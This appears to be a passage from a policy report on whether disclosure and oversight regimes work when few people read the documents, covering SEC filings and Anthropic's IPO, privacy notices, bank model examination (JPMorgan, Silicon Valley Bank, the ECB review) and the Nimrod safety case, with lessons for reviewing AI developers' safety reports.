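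Few people seem to open the reports when they come out. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald analysed the 2003 to 2012 server logs of EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Excluding requests from automated programs, they found that investors requested the average company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after its filing. This undercounts readers, because people can also get reports from the company's website or a commercial data service. Programs also read filings, and some companies now write with them in mind. A few readers may be enough for a market, since a handful of well-funded investors can move a price by trading on what they find.

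Prices often do not move soon after a company discloses bad news, though they should if those few were doing the job. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen (who also worked on the study of December drug approvals), Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared the wording of companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with that of earlier ones. Most companies repeat much of the previous text, so a substantial change tends to mean that something has happened, usually something bad. An investor who bought the companies whose reports had changed least and bet against those whose reports had changed most would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month after the usual adjustments for risk.

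Share prices barely reacted when the reports came out. They drifted over the following months as the news reached investors in other ways, such as through poor earnings. The highest return comes from the most favourable version of the strategy, before trading costs, so it probably overstates what anyone could have earned. Even so, the delay strongly suggests that investors do not promptly read everything that matters, since anyone could have found these changes by comparing two public documents.

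The threat of punishment from the SEC has also weakened recently. The agency started ten accounting and auditing cases in 2025, 68 percent fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. Its head of enforcement has said that she cares more about the quality of cases than their number. Cornerstone Research's *Summary of SEC Enforcement Activity* reports 56 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025, down 30 percent, and notes that such falls are normal when the SEC's leadership changes. Companies can still be held liable through private lawsuits, which do not depend on the SEC's priorities.

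The argument for private readers is therefore strongest where a reader can profit from finding a problem and the people it harms can sue. Both conditions hold fairly well for accounting fraud, though the response is often late even then. They hold less well for AI safety. A short seller gains from exposing a dangerous model only if the danger lowers the company's share price, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt own no shares in the developer. They might be able to sue for their injuries, but compensating them afterwards is much worse than preventing the catastrophe.

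### Anthropic's share offering

In 2026 the SEC had to review a leading AI developer's account of its own risks. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on June 1 and said it could go public once the SEC completed its review. The document became public on October 26, according to Revell's *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (2026), so SEC staff had almost five months to question the company before the public could read its answers. On November 10 Anthropic set a price range that would raise around $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*, and its shares began trading on November 19.

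Staff had far more power over this document than over an annual report, because Anthropic could not sell its shares until they declared the registration effective. They could also raise concerns before the decision, which METR could not do with the August risk report.

But the SEC's staff check whether a company has met its duty to tell investors enough about the risks to their money. If Anthropic says clearly that its models could cause a catastrophe, it has met that duty, and the SEC has no authority to decide that the risk is too high for the public. The SEC's reviewers are also trained mainly for financial questions. *More SOX* (2022), a post on a website for securities lawyers, explains that Sarbanes-Oxley made the division larger and much more focused on accounting, because accounting fraud had led to the law. An accountant can tell whether Anthropic has described its revenue properly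 but is less likely to know whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good.

Anthropic's IPO filing covered safety among its listed risks, which ranged from the company's conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the risk section at 94 pages, about half the length of the August risk report. An amended version in November included Anthropic's statement that it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

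Within two days of Anthropic's S-1 filing, the outside commentator Zvi Mowshowitz published a close reading of it, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He complained that the company played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. He also thought that most such filings were repetitive boilerplate. Mowshowitz already followed Anthropic closely, and an investor who knew the company only from the filing would have found it harder to notice what the company played down.

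New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its initial public offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He had no power to delay the offering, and Anthropic went ahead with it.

The public does not yet know whether SEC staff asked Anthropic about safety, or what they asked. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so under the 20-business-day rule the staff's letters should not appear before mid-December 2026. The correspondence may then show whether Anthropic added the statement about the research threshold on its own initiative or in response to a question from the staff.

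## Privacy notices

A privacy notice, or privacy policy, is the page where a website or app states what personal data it collects, what it does with the data and who else receives them. In the United States, customers are meant to check these notices. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, worried that new laws would stifle the young internet, so it encouraged companies to post notices voluntarily. The plan was that customers would read the notices and avoid companies whose practices they disliked, and competition would push the other companies to improve. But customers had no training in reviewing the notices and no power to demand more information from a company.

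### How long it would take to read them all

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated what would happen if Americans read privacy notices, as the FTC hoped they would. The notices of the 75 popular websites they studied ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical reading speed for someone with a high school education, the median notice takes about 10 minutes to read.

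The number of sites was harder to estimate, because the audience-research company Nielsen counted them only by the week and the month. From Nielsen's figures, McDonald and Cranor put the average American at 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying by twelve would count many of the same sites again and again. Nielsen's data showed people visiting 25 sites a week at work but only 66 a month, when four weeks of entirely new sites would have made 100. McDonald and Cranor therefore kept 66 percent of the yearly work total and, by the same method, 74 percent of the home total. This left 467 sites at work and 995 at home:

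1,462 notices × 10 minutes = 244 hours a year

That is 40 minutes a day. Their range runs from 181 to 304 hours. (Their conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match their own table but turns up in later work such as *PolicyGPT* (2023).)

They converted the hours into money by valuing time at work at twice the average wage, or $35.86 an hour, because an employer loses overheads as well as wages. They valued leisure at a quarter of the wage, or $4.48 an hour. The total was $3,534 a person, or $781 billion for the 221 million Americans online. By comparison, online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion in 2007.

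The discount for repeat visits is probably the weakest step. Someone who returns to the same sites within a month will probably keep returning all year, so 1,462 sites a year looks too high. The estimate also assumes that people would read every site's notice, even those of sites that ask for nothing sensitive. On the other hand, legal prose is slow to read, and a customer comparing shops would also have to read the notices of the shops they rejected, which McDonald and Cranor thought might double the cost. The dollar figure depends heavily on how they priced working time, since the third of notices read at work accounts for almost four-fifths of it.

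Even skimming every notice for one simple fact would take 154 hours a year. McDonald and Cranor based this estimate on a test in which people online took about six minutes to find a company's street address, which was always in the last few lines of its notice.

Notices have become longer since then. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) found that the average notice had 4,191 words in March 2021, almost twice as many as ten years earlier. Wagner estimated that reading them all, at 17 minutes each, would take more than 400 hours a year, but updated only the length of the notices and kept the 2008 count of sites. NordVPN (2023), which sells privacy software, estimated that reading the notices of 96 American sites would take 46.6 hours a month. It measured the notices of only the 20 most popular sites and assumed that the others were as long.

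*Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) used a broader sample and found a median length of 1,522 words in 2019. That would lower the yearly total to about 150 hours, which is still nearly four weeks of full-time work.

### What people do instead

The communication researchers Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service let NameDrop share members' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required members to give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent of participants accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed these clauses.

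Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also wrote a privacy policy for NameDrop. In a summary submitted to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, they reported that 74 percent of the 543 participants skipped it with a "quick join" button, and that the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. The participants were students, who may have trusted a university study not to harm them. But in a later study of older adults, 77.6 percent agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, according to YFile, York University's news service.

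Real shoppers seem to read even less. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it. Software licences differ from privacy notices, but reading them takes the same sort of effort at the same inconvenient moment.

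Some economists and judges have argued that a few customers who read the terms can protect the rest, because a seller who cannot tell which customers read them has to offer everyone terms that the readers will accept. The best-known version of this argument uses an example in which a third of buyers are well informed. In a 2009 version of their study, Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a software company to offer one generous term, maintenance and support. They concluded that the company would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to offer that term, and that this would probably hold even with ten times as many readers. They accept that concern for its reputation might still restrain a seller.

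Displaying the terms more prominently does not help much either. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2012) found that it had little effect on how many shoppers read a licence, and that those who did read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided.

### The dispute over mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws meant to protect people by informing them usually fail, because many things have to go right. Lawmakers must pick the right facts, and companies must explain them properly. The customer must then notice the document, read it, understand it and make a better decision because of it.

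A notice that would be worth reading by itself may also not be worth reading on top of all the others. A person who takes out a loan, sees a doctor and installs an app in the same week may receive hundreds of pages. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that shorter documents would solve this, because many of the decisions are complicated and a short text must leave out important details. They think lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and hardly anyone opposes it. Lawmakers may then pass a disclosure law instead of a rule that would have protected people directly.

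The usual reply comes from *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. The book compares disclosure schemes in several fields and finds that some worked. The successful schemes gave people simple, comparable information when they were choosing, and companies could see customers responding and had a reason to improve. One of the main examples is Los Angeles County, where restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie had linked these grades to a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness.

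Later research has weakened that example. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed in 2019 that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California just before the grades began. The apparent improvement also showed up in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

Both camps would expect a 2,500-word notice on a sign-up page to fail, because it carries no grade and often there is nothing to compare it with. McDonald and Cranor point out that Wikipedia, for instance, has no direct substitute. The camps disagree about whether a better design would fix the problem. Even if the Los Angeles grades did work, customers could rely on a single letter only because a government inspector had already checked the kitchen.

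### Short notices and labels

Better design helps people who are already looking for something. Cranor and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a privacy "nutrition label", a one-page grid modelled on food labels. In a 2010 study led by Patrick Kelley, the 764 participants found information more quickly and accurately with standard formats like this one than with ordinary policies. But the researchers had given them questions to answer, which websites do not do.

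In a more realistic test in 2016, Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people either ordinary or simplified privacy notices before asking them for intimate information. Simplification made little or no difference to what people understood or how much they revealed. Ben-Shahar had a position to defend, but the result is consistent with Marotta-Wurgler's findings about shoppers.

Apple introduced privacy labels in its app store in 2020, and Google followed in 2022. The labels come close to what Fung and his colleagues recommend, because they use a standard format and people can see them before downloading an app. However, developers fill in the labels themselves.

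The labels are often wrong. *Lalaine* (2022) tested 5,102 apps and found that Apple's labels for 3,423 of them (67 percent) did not match how the apps handled data. Nearly all of these labels omitted some data or the purpose of collecting them. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) compared labels in Google's store with the developers' own privacy policies. The two conflicted for about 53 percent of 7,770 popular games and 61 percent of 1,711 other apps.

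Silva and colleagues also examined the games' code to find out which document was wrong when the privacy policy and the label conflicted. The policies disclosed 66.8 percent of the potential accesses to sensitive data, and the labels only 36.4 percent. The real gaps could be smaller, because an app may contain code that it never runs, but the labels were clearly less complete than the policies. An earlier study they cite monitored nearly 5,000 Android apps in use and found that 81 percent misrepresented their data practices in the label.

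Some of this is probably honest error. Developers struggle with Google's abstract definitions, and *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites evidence that some labels report more data collection than they should. A customer can read a label in seconds but has no way of checking it. Silva and colleagues note that regulators usually act against an app only after users complain.

### Software that reads the notices

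P3P, an early attempt to have software read privacy notices, relied on companies to publish them in a coded format that a web browser could compare with the user's preferences. Wagner explains that no law required it and few sites adopted it. Many of the coded notices contained errors that companies seldom corrected, and nothing ensured that they matched the written versions.

Later programs read the ordinary text. One of the best known, Polisis, was built using 130,000 policies. *PolicyGPT* reports that Polisis was 88.4 percent accurate on OPP-115, a collection of 115 website policies that legal experts labelled by hand.

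Most recent studies use large language models and report an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and drops when a program misses things or raises false alarms. In *Let's Measure the Elephant in the Room* (2025), the best models scored about 0.9 or higher on most tasks. Much of that score came from correctly reporting that a passage contained nothing relevant. On passages that did contain something relevant, they scored between 0.5 and 0.7.

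Results depend heavily on the type of task. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave ten app policies to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models checked the policies against a list of disclosures that European law requires, their best F1 score was 94 percent, compared with 48 percent for an older specialised tool.

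The models did much worse at finding contradictions within a policy. They flagged 120, of which only 18 were real, although Aryal and colleagues counted borderline cases as mistakes. The researchers ran each model with a simple and a detailed prompt. Of the 18 real contradictions, 15 appeared in only one of the four combinations of model and prompt, and any single run would have missed most of the 18. The older tools found no real contradictions.

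*Decoding the Legalese* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to extract statements from 10,000 privacy policies. Human checkers judged about 99 percent of a sample of these statements valid. When a person and the model independently classified the statements' details, they agreed between 52 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the question. Where they disagreed, a second person chose between the two answers without knowing which was the model's. The second person showed a statistically significant preference for the model's answers on four of the 17 questions and for the first person's on none.

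The checkers sampled only what the model had extracted, so this test could not measure how much the model had missed. OpenAI's content filter also blocked part of the analysis for 699 of the websites.

The wording of the policies causes some of the disagreement. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) cites research in which even privacy experts interpreted the same policy differently. The language a policy is written in is less of a barrier than it used to be. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reported that a model achieved F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94 across all 24 official EU languages, though they tested it mostly on machine translations of English policies.

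A regulator could therefore use software to read every privacy notice in its country at modest cost, which no human staff could do. But reading a notice, however accurately, shows only what the company says it does. The researchers who found false labels also had to examine the apps.

### How an unread notice still binds

US law forbids deceptive business practices, and a company can break that law by posting one privacy policy and following another. The FTC does not have to find a customer who read the policy and believed it. McDonald and Cranor explain that companies did not at first have to post a notice, but any notice they posted became enforceable.

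The FTC once held Cartmanager to privacy notices that other companies had written. Cartmanager supplied shopping-cart software to online shops that had promised not to sell their customers' data, and it secretly rented out lists of those customers. It had no privacy policy of its own, so the FTC argued that it had acted unfairly by violating its clients' policies. Cartmanager settled in 2005 and gave up the roughly $9,000 it had made from the rentals.

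This approach saves FTC staff from having to review millions of notices in advance. A complaint or a news story directs them to one company, and they can demand its records and compare what it did with what it promised. But as with lawsuits over false securities filings, the penalty comes after the harm, and only if someone finds out. The Cartmanager settlement was also too small to deter many companies.

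Enforcement of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. According to Wagner, 72 percent of sentences in privacy policies in 2021 contained at least one word that made the meaning less clear, such as "mainly" or "significant". Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, put the figure at 75 percent for AI companies in 2025. They also found that the French AI company Mistral first said it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its data, then changed this to "good practices". Tao and colleagues suspect that the filtering turned out to be difficult.

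A regulator might be able to treat a false statement in an AI company's system card as deception too, if it mattered to customers. The statement would have to be specific enough to be false. If a company writes that its filters run on every conversation, an investigator can check the logs, but it would be very hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

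## Bank examiners and the models banks rely on

The FTC usually hears about a false privacy notice through a complaint or a news story. Bank examiners don't have to wait for either, because they have a legal right to enter a bank and ask for almost any record. Some work inside the largest banks all year.

Much of what bank examiners check comes from models. In banking, a model is a calculation that uses statistics or economic theory to turn data into an estimate, such as how many borrowers will default or how much a trading desk could lose in a day. A large bank can have thousands of them. With its supervisor's permission, a bank can also use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. A model that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has a reason to prefer optimistic models. An overseer reading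 an AI developer's risk report has much the same problem, because the company that gains from a low estimate also designed most of the tests.

### Working inside the bank

Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their businesses and risk limits. Supervisors spend most of their time on these reports. They also meet regularly with the banks' managers, and each year they choose some subjects to examine in depth.

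In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stations examiners permanently in the offices of the biggest ones. Anthropic has compared the access it gives METR's staff to this arrangement. British supervisors mostly visit banks rather than work in their offices. Where examiners work probably matters less than whether they stay with the same bank long enough to know how it works and whom to ask.

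Supervisors first check whether a bank has a sound process for managing its risks, rather than trying to recalculate them all. They look at the underlying data when a subject is especially important or an answer seems wrong. For models, examiners therefore mostly review the work of the bank's own reviewers.

### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The US Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, sets out what those internal reviewers should do. A bank should start with an inventory of every model it uses, is developing or has recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible for it and the dates of past and planned checks. The inventory also helps the bank see where one mistake could distort several estimates because models feed into others or share an assumption.

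The bank then decides which models matter most. Many banks do this by rating each model on how complex and uncertain it is and how much money depends on it. They examine the highest-rated models more often and more thoroughly.

Before using an important model, the bank should have it validated by people who did not build it and have no stake in the result. Validators check whether the theory and data make sense, whether the model still works as conditions change, and whether its estimates match what later happened. For example, they can compare value-at-risk, or VaR, a common measure, with actual losses. A trading desk with a 95 percent daily VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on about one day in 20, or 12 or 13 days in a trading year. If it loses more than that on 40 days, the model is wrong. Nobody can run this check on an AI developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe,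 because there are no past catastrophes to count.

Validators should re-review each model at least once a year. If they find serious flaws, the bank should stop using the model or restrict it tightly until someone fixes them.

Regulators call all this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. A validator needs the right incentives, competence and influence, and is not much use without all three. A skilled mathematician whose bonus depends on the trading desk has a reason to approve its model. An independent auditor who cannot follow the mathematics will miss the error, and an independent expert whom managers can ignore will find it but not get it fixed. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggest judging influence partly by whether the bank has changed models after validation. They also warn against relying on a model's users to challenge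 it, since users are less likely to question a result that favours them.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since relaxed these expectations. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

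The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still calls for effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. But it drops the yearly review, and how often a bank checks a model now depends on the model. The regulators used to tell banks they should keep a full inventory of their models, and now describe this as common industry practice. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, if it takes extra care.

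The biggest change may be that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although examiners can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice. There is a reasonable case for this, since a small bank can waste a lot of effort validating a model that hardly affects anything, and examiners may insist on paperwork because it is easy to check. But an examiner who finds that nobody independent has checked an important model must now show that this is unsafe, which takes more time and evidence than pointing to the guidance.

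The regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but still expect banks to have suitable controls for both. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, said that regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. The OCC also withdrew its handbook for examining models.

### How examiners choose what to open

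That handbook, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), shows how an examiner can assess thousands of models without reading thousands of files. The examiner begins with earlier examination papers, internal and external audit reports and the list of problems the bank has not yet fixed. The examiner then asks managers what has changed since the last examination, and decides what to cover and whether to bring in the OCC's economists. The handbook's procedures fill many pages, but examiners seldom need all of them.

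The examiner then confirms that the inventory is up to date and selects a sample of model files. In each file, the examiner looks for the model's assumptions, data sources, test results and known limits, and the reasons for choosing it. The FDIC has also told its examiners to review a sample to see whether the bank follows its own policies.

Sampling works well for finding widespread problems. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models, and 50 of them have badly deficient files. An examiner who opens 20 files at random has nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 50. But if only one model in the bank is dangerously wrong, the same sample has a 2 percent chance of including it. Examiners can improve those odds by choosing high-rated models, but then they depend on the bank having rated its models honestly.

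### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, checked many models in a single review. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, supervisors worried that banks with similar loans were calculating very different capital requirements because their models differed. The ECB began preparing the review in 2016 and carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. It published the results in *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021).

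The project's investigators examined nearly all the models for market risk and for counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay), but banks had too many credit models to examine them all. The ECB chose credit models that covered a lot of lending or seemed to perform badly, judging by the banks' own validators and auditors, comparisons between banks, and supervisors' opinions. The chosen models covered 66 percent of the relevant lending.

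Each team used standard data requests and tests, interviewed the bank's staff and drafted a report. Specialists from the ECB, and usually from another country's authority, then checked the draft so that similar faults would lead to similar findings. The bank could comment before the ECB issued a binding decision.

The teams made more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, and rated roughly 30 percent of them high or very high in severity. Banks often misestimated how much of a loan they lose when a borrower defaults. The teams found at least one severe problem with this estimate in 95 percent of the investigations of household and small-business models that covered it. Some findings across the project had an innocent explanation, since national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently before the ECB took over.

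The ECB generally let banks keep using their models, but it often restricted them or required more cautious calculations until the banks had fixed the problems. It estimates that these limits and the model changes it approved during the investigations raised risk-weighted assets under the investigated models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments with riskier ones counted more heavily, and they determine how much capital it needs. At the basic minimum of 8 percent, the increase requires €22 billion more capital. The ECB was measuring the effect of its own project, and banks had requested some of the model changes themselves, so the inspections do not account for all of the increase. But a reviewer working only from the banks' documents would very likely have produced a much smaller one. The ECB concluded that on-site inspection was the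 best way to find weaknesses in models, though it costs more than reviewing documents.

The review also suggests limits to how far a supervisor can rely on a bank's own validators. The ECB looked at how 55 of the banks managed their credit models and sent each a letter about practices that fell short. Of the 45 more serious findings that came with binding decisions, 14 concerned internal validation, more than any other subject. Some banks had not made their validators properly independent.

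National authorities staffed most of the investigations, according to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*. Even so, the ECB had to hire consultants, recruit new staff and borrow people from other inspections. Before the project began, it already lacked the staff to handle banks' routine requests to approve new or changed models. Afterwards it faced more requests, because banks had to change their models to fix the problems investigators had found. The ECB responded by adding staff and by cutting the number of investigations, using lighter checks for less important models and encouraging banks to have fewer of them.

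### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which pay out depending on whether companies default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, made the trades. The office's positions were so large that other traders called one of its employees the London Whale.

In January 2012 the office went over its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. JPMorgan temporarily raised the bank-wide limit, and at the end of the month it switched to a new VaR model for the portfolio. The new model cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. JPMorgan's own investigation later found that staff had been copying data into the model's spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which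 made price swings look half as large. The office had pressed the bank's model reviewers to hurry, and they approved the model before some of the fixes they wanted were finished. The 2011 guidance was already in force, so JPMorgan had a validation process, but that process failed to provide effective challenge.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a 300-page report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces what they received. JPMorgan regularly emailed the OCC updates on its value-at-risk (VaR). In January 2012, it disclosed in these updates that it was over its VaR limit and that a new model was about to reduce the figure. When the figure fell, the bank said the new model was the reason. The OCC did not follow up at the time.

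JPMorgan also sent the OCC reports showing that it had broken its risk limits hundreds of times, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*. OCC officials told a Senate hearing that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. One of them agreed that the new risk measure should have been a red flag. Early in 2012, the bank stopped sending its regular management reports on the investment office, and the OCC did not ask for the missing ones until newspapers wrote about the trades in April.

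This was mostly a failure to read. The examiners had the relevant notices and did not need to understand the model to see that something was odd. They could have asked which positions the bank had sold to halve its risk. Their priorities had some logic, since the office was supposed to invest cautiously and an examiner at a bank of that size has to ignore a great deal. Even a better reading of the risk emails would not have revealed that managers pressed traders to understate their losses by about $660 million over several months.

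### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies in California and held their deposits. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve published its own account seven weeks later, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (problems examiners had formally told it to fix), about three times the average for similar banks.

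Several findings were close to the cause of the collapse. In 2021 examiners issued six about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash. They added three about its board, risk management and internal audit in May 2022, and lowered its management rating that August. They also began preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but had not issued it when the bank failed.

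Silicon Valley Bank had changed a model too. Its calculations showed that higher interest rates would hurt it badly, so in April 2022 it began assuming that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank's bonds and deposits had not changed. In November, examiners formally told the bank that its interest-rate modelling was unreliable.

The examiners had therefore read enough to know that the bank was badly run. Barr's review found that they were too slow to act, partly because supervisors had been under pressure in previous years to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. Waiting for more evidence is sensible when a problem develops slowly, but this bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

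But the examiners knew less than the count of 31 suggests. Some of the findings concerned other subjects, such as information security. Examiners had also noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021 but did not make them formal findings, and they did not grasp how exposed the bank had become as it tripled in size. More time spent reading might have helped with that, but it would have done little about the findings they had already written down. Acting on those required someone willing to restrict the bank before it had fixed the problems.

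### Staffing and capture

Despite these failures, there is good evidence that examiners reduce risk. In 1983, the federal office supervising savings banks in part of the southern United States moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared the savings banks under that office with similar ones elsewhere. The office's banks, which examiners now visited less often, took more risks and were more likely to fail. The banks' behavior did not cause the move, so the loss of examiners is a likely explanation.

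The obvious drawback is that dedicated teams require many people. They are affordable for eight giant banks but would not be for thousands of small ones. AI would be easier to cover because 20 examiners for each of five developers would total only 100 people, though finding 100 with the right skills would be hard. Staffing can also fall behind the industry's growth. According to Barr's review, the Federal Reserve's supervisory workforce shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent. In late 2025 his successor, Michelle Bowman, told staff that she planned to cut the Washington supervision division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

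Examiners who spend years with one company may also start to favour it, which economists call capture. Some may go easy on a bank because they hope to work there. The evidence for this is mixed. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. That fits better with banks paying for people who understand the rules than with banks rewarding leniency.

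Examiners can also be captured without any hope of a job at the bank. They depend on the bank's staff for information, see them every day and may come to share their view of what is normal. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why it had missed so much before the financial crisis. Through interviews, Beim found a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and hesitated to raise concerns with their own superiors. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Interviews cannot show how common this was, but the criticism came from people inside the institution.

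Supervisors have some defences. They can move examiners to another bank every few years, but they then lose much of what those examiners have learned. US law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government. The ECB's consultants posed a similar problem because their firms might also want work from the banks, so the ECB required separate teams and a waiting period before the consultants could take related assignments. The ECB also had specialists from another country check each draft, which may be the most useful defence because those specialists had not spent months getting to know the bank's staff.

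## Two safety cases and what their reviewers did

JPMorgan's examiners had to pick the warning out of everything else the bank sent them. A safety case should be easier to check because the developer has already written out the argument, but that only helps if somebody reads it. Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft and accepted it without reading it properly. In 2026, six people from outside Google DeepMind spent three months reviewing the company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

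### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Most likely, fuel overflowed during the refuelling, ran back along the fuselage and seeped into an enclosed bay, where a hot-air pipe ignited it. Engineers had put the pipe there in about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had added to the danger.

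Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, so the ministry had a good chance to find the flaw. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry into why it didn't. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built the aircraft, did the first two phases, and the ministry team in charge of the Nimrod fleet did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost several hundred thousand pounds, as Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers.

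BAE had to list the aircraft's hazards, work out how serious each was and check whether anything controlled it. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which a training company has reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air pipe.

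At handover meetings in 2004, BAE let the ministry and QinetiQ believe that it had finished the work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell them how many hazards remained. Either could have found out from BAE's reports, but the ministry's team did not read these carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work during a PowerPoint session without having read any of them. The ministry's team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

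BAE said in response to the review that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true of the fire, but whether anyone read the reports is a separate question.

### Errors that a reader could have caught

Reading the safety case through would have revealed the unfinished hazard assessments, even to someone who didn't understand aircraft. An intake check that required a rating for every hazard would have revealed them too.

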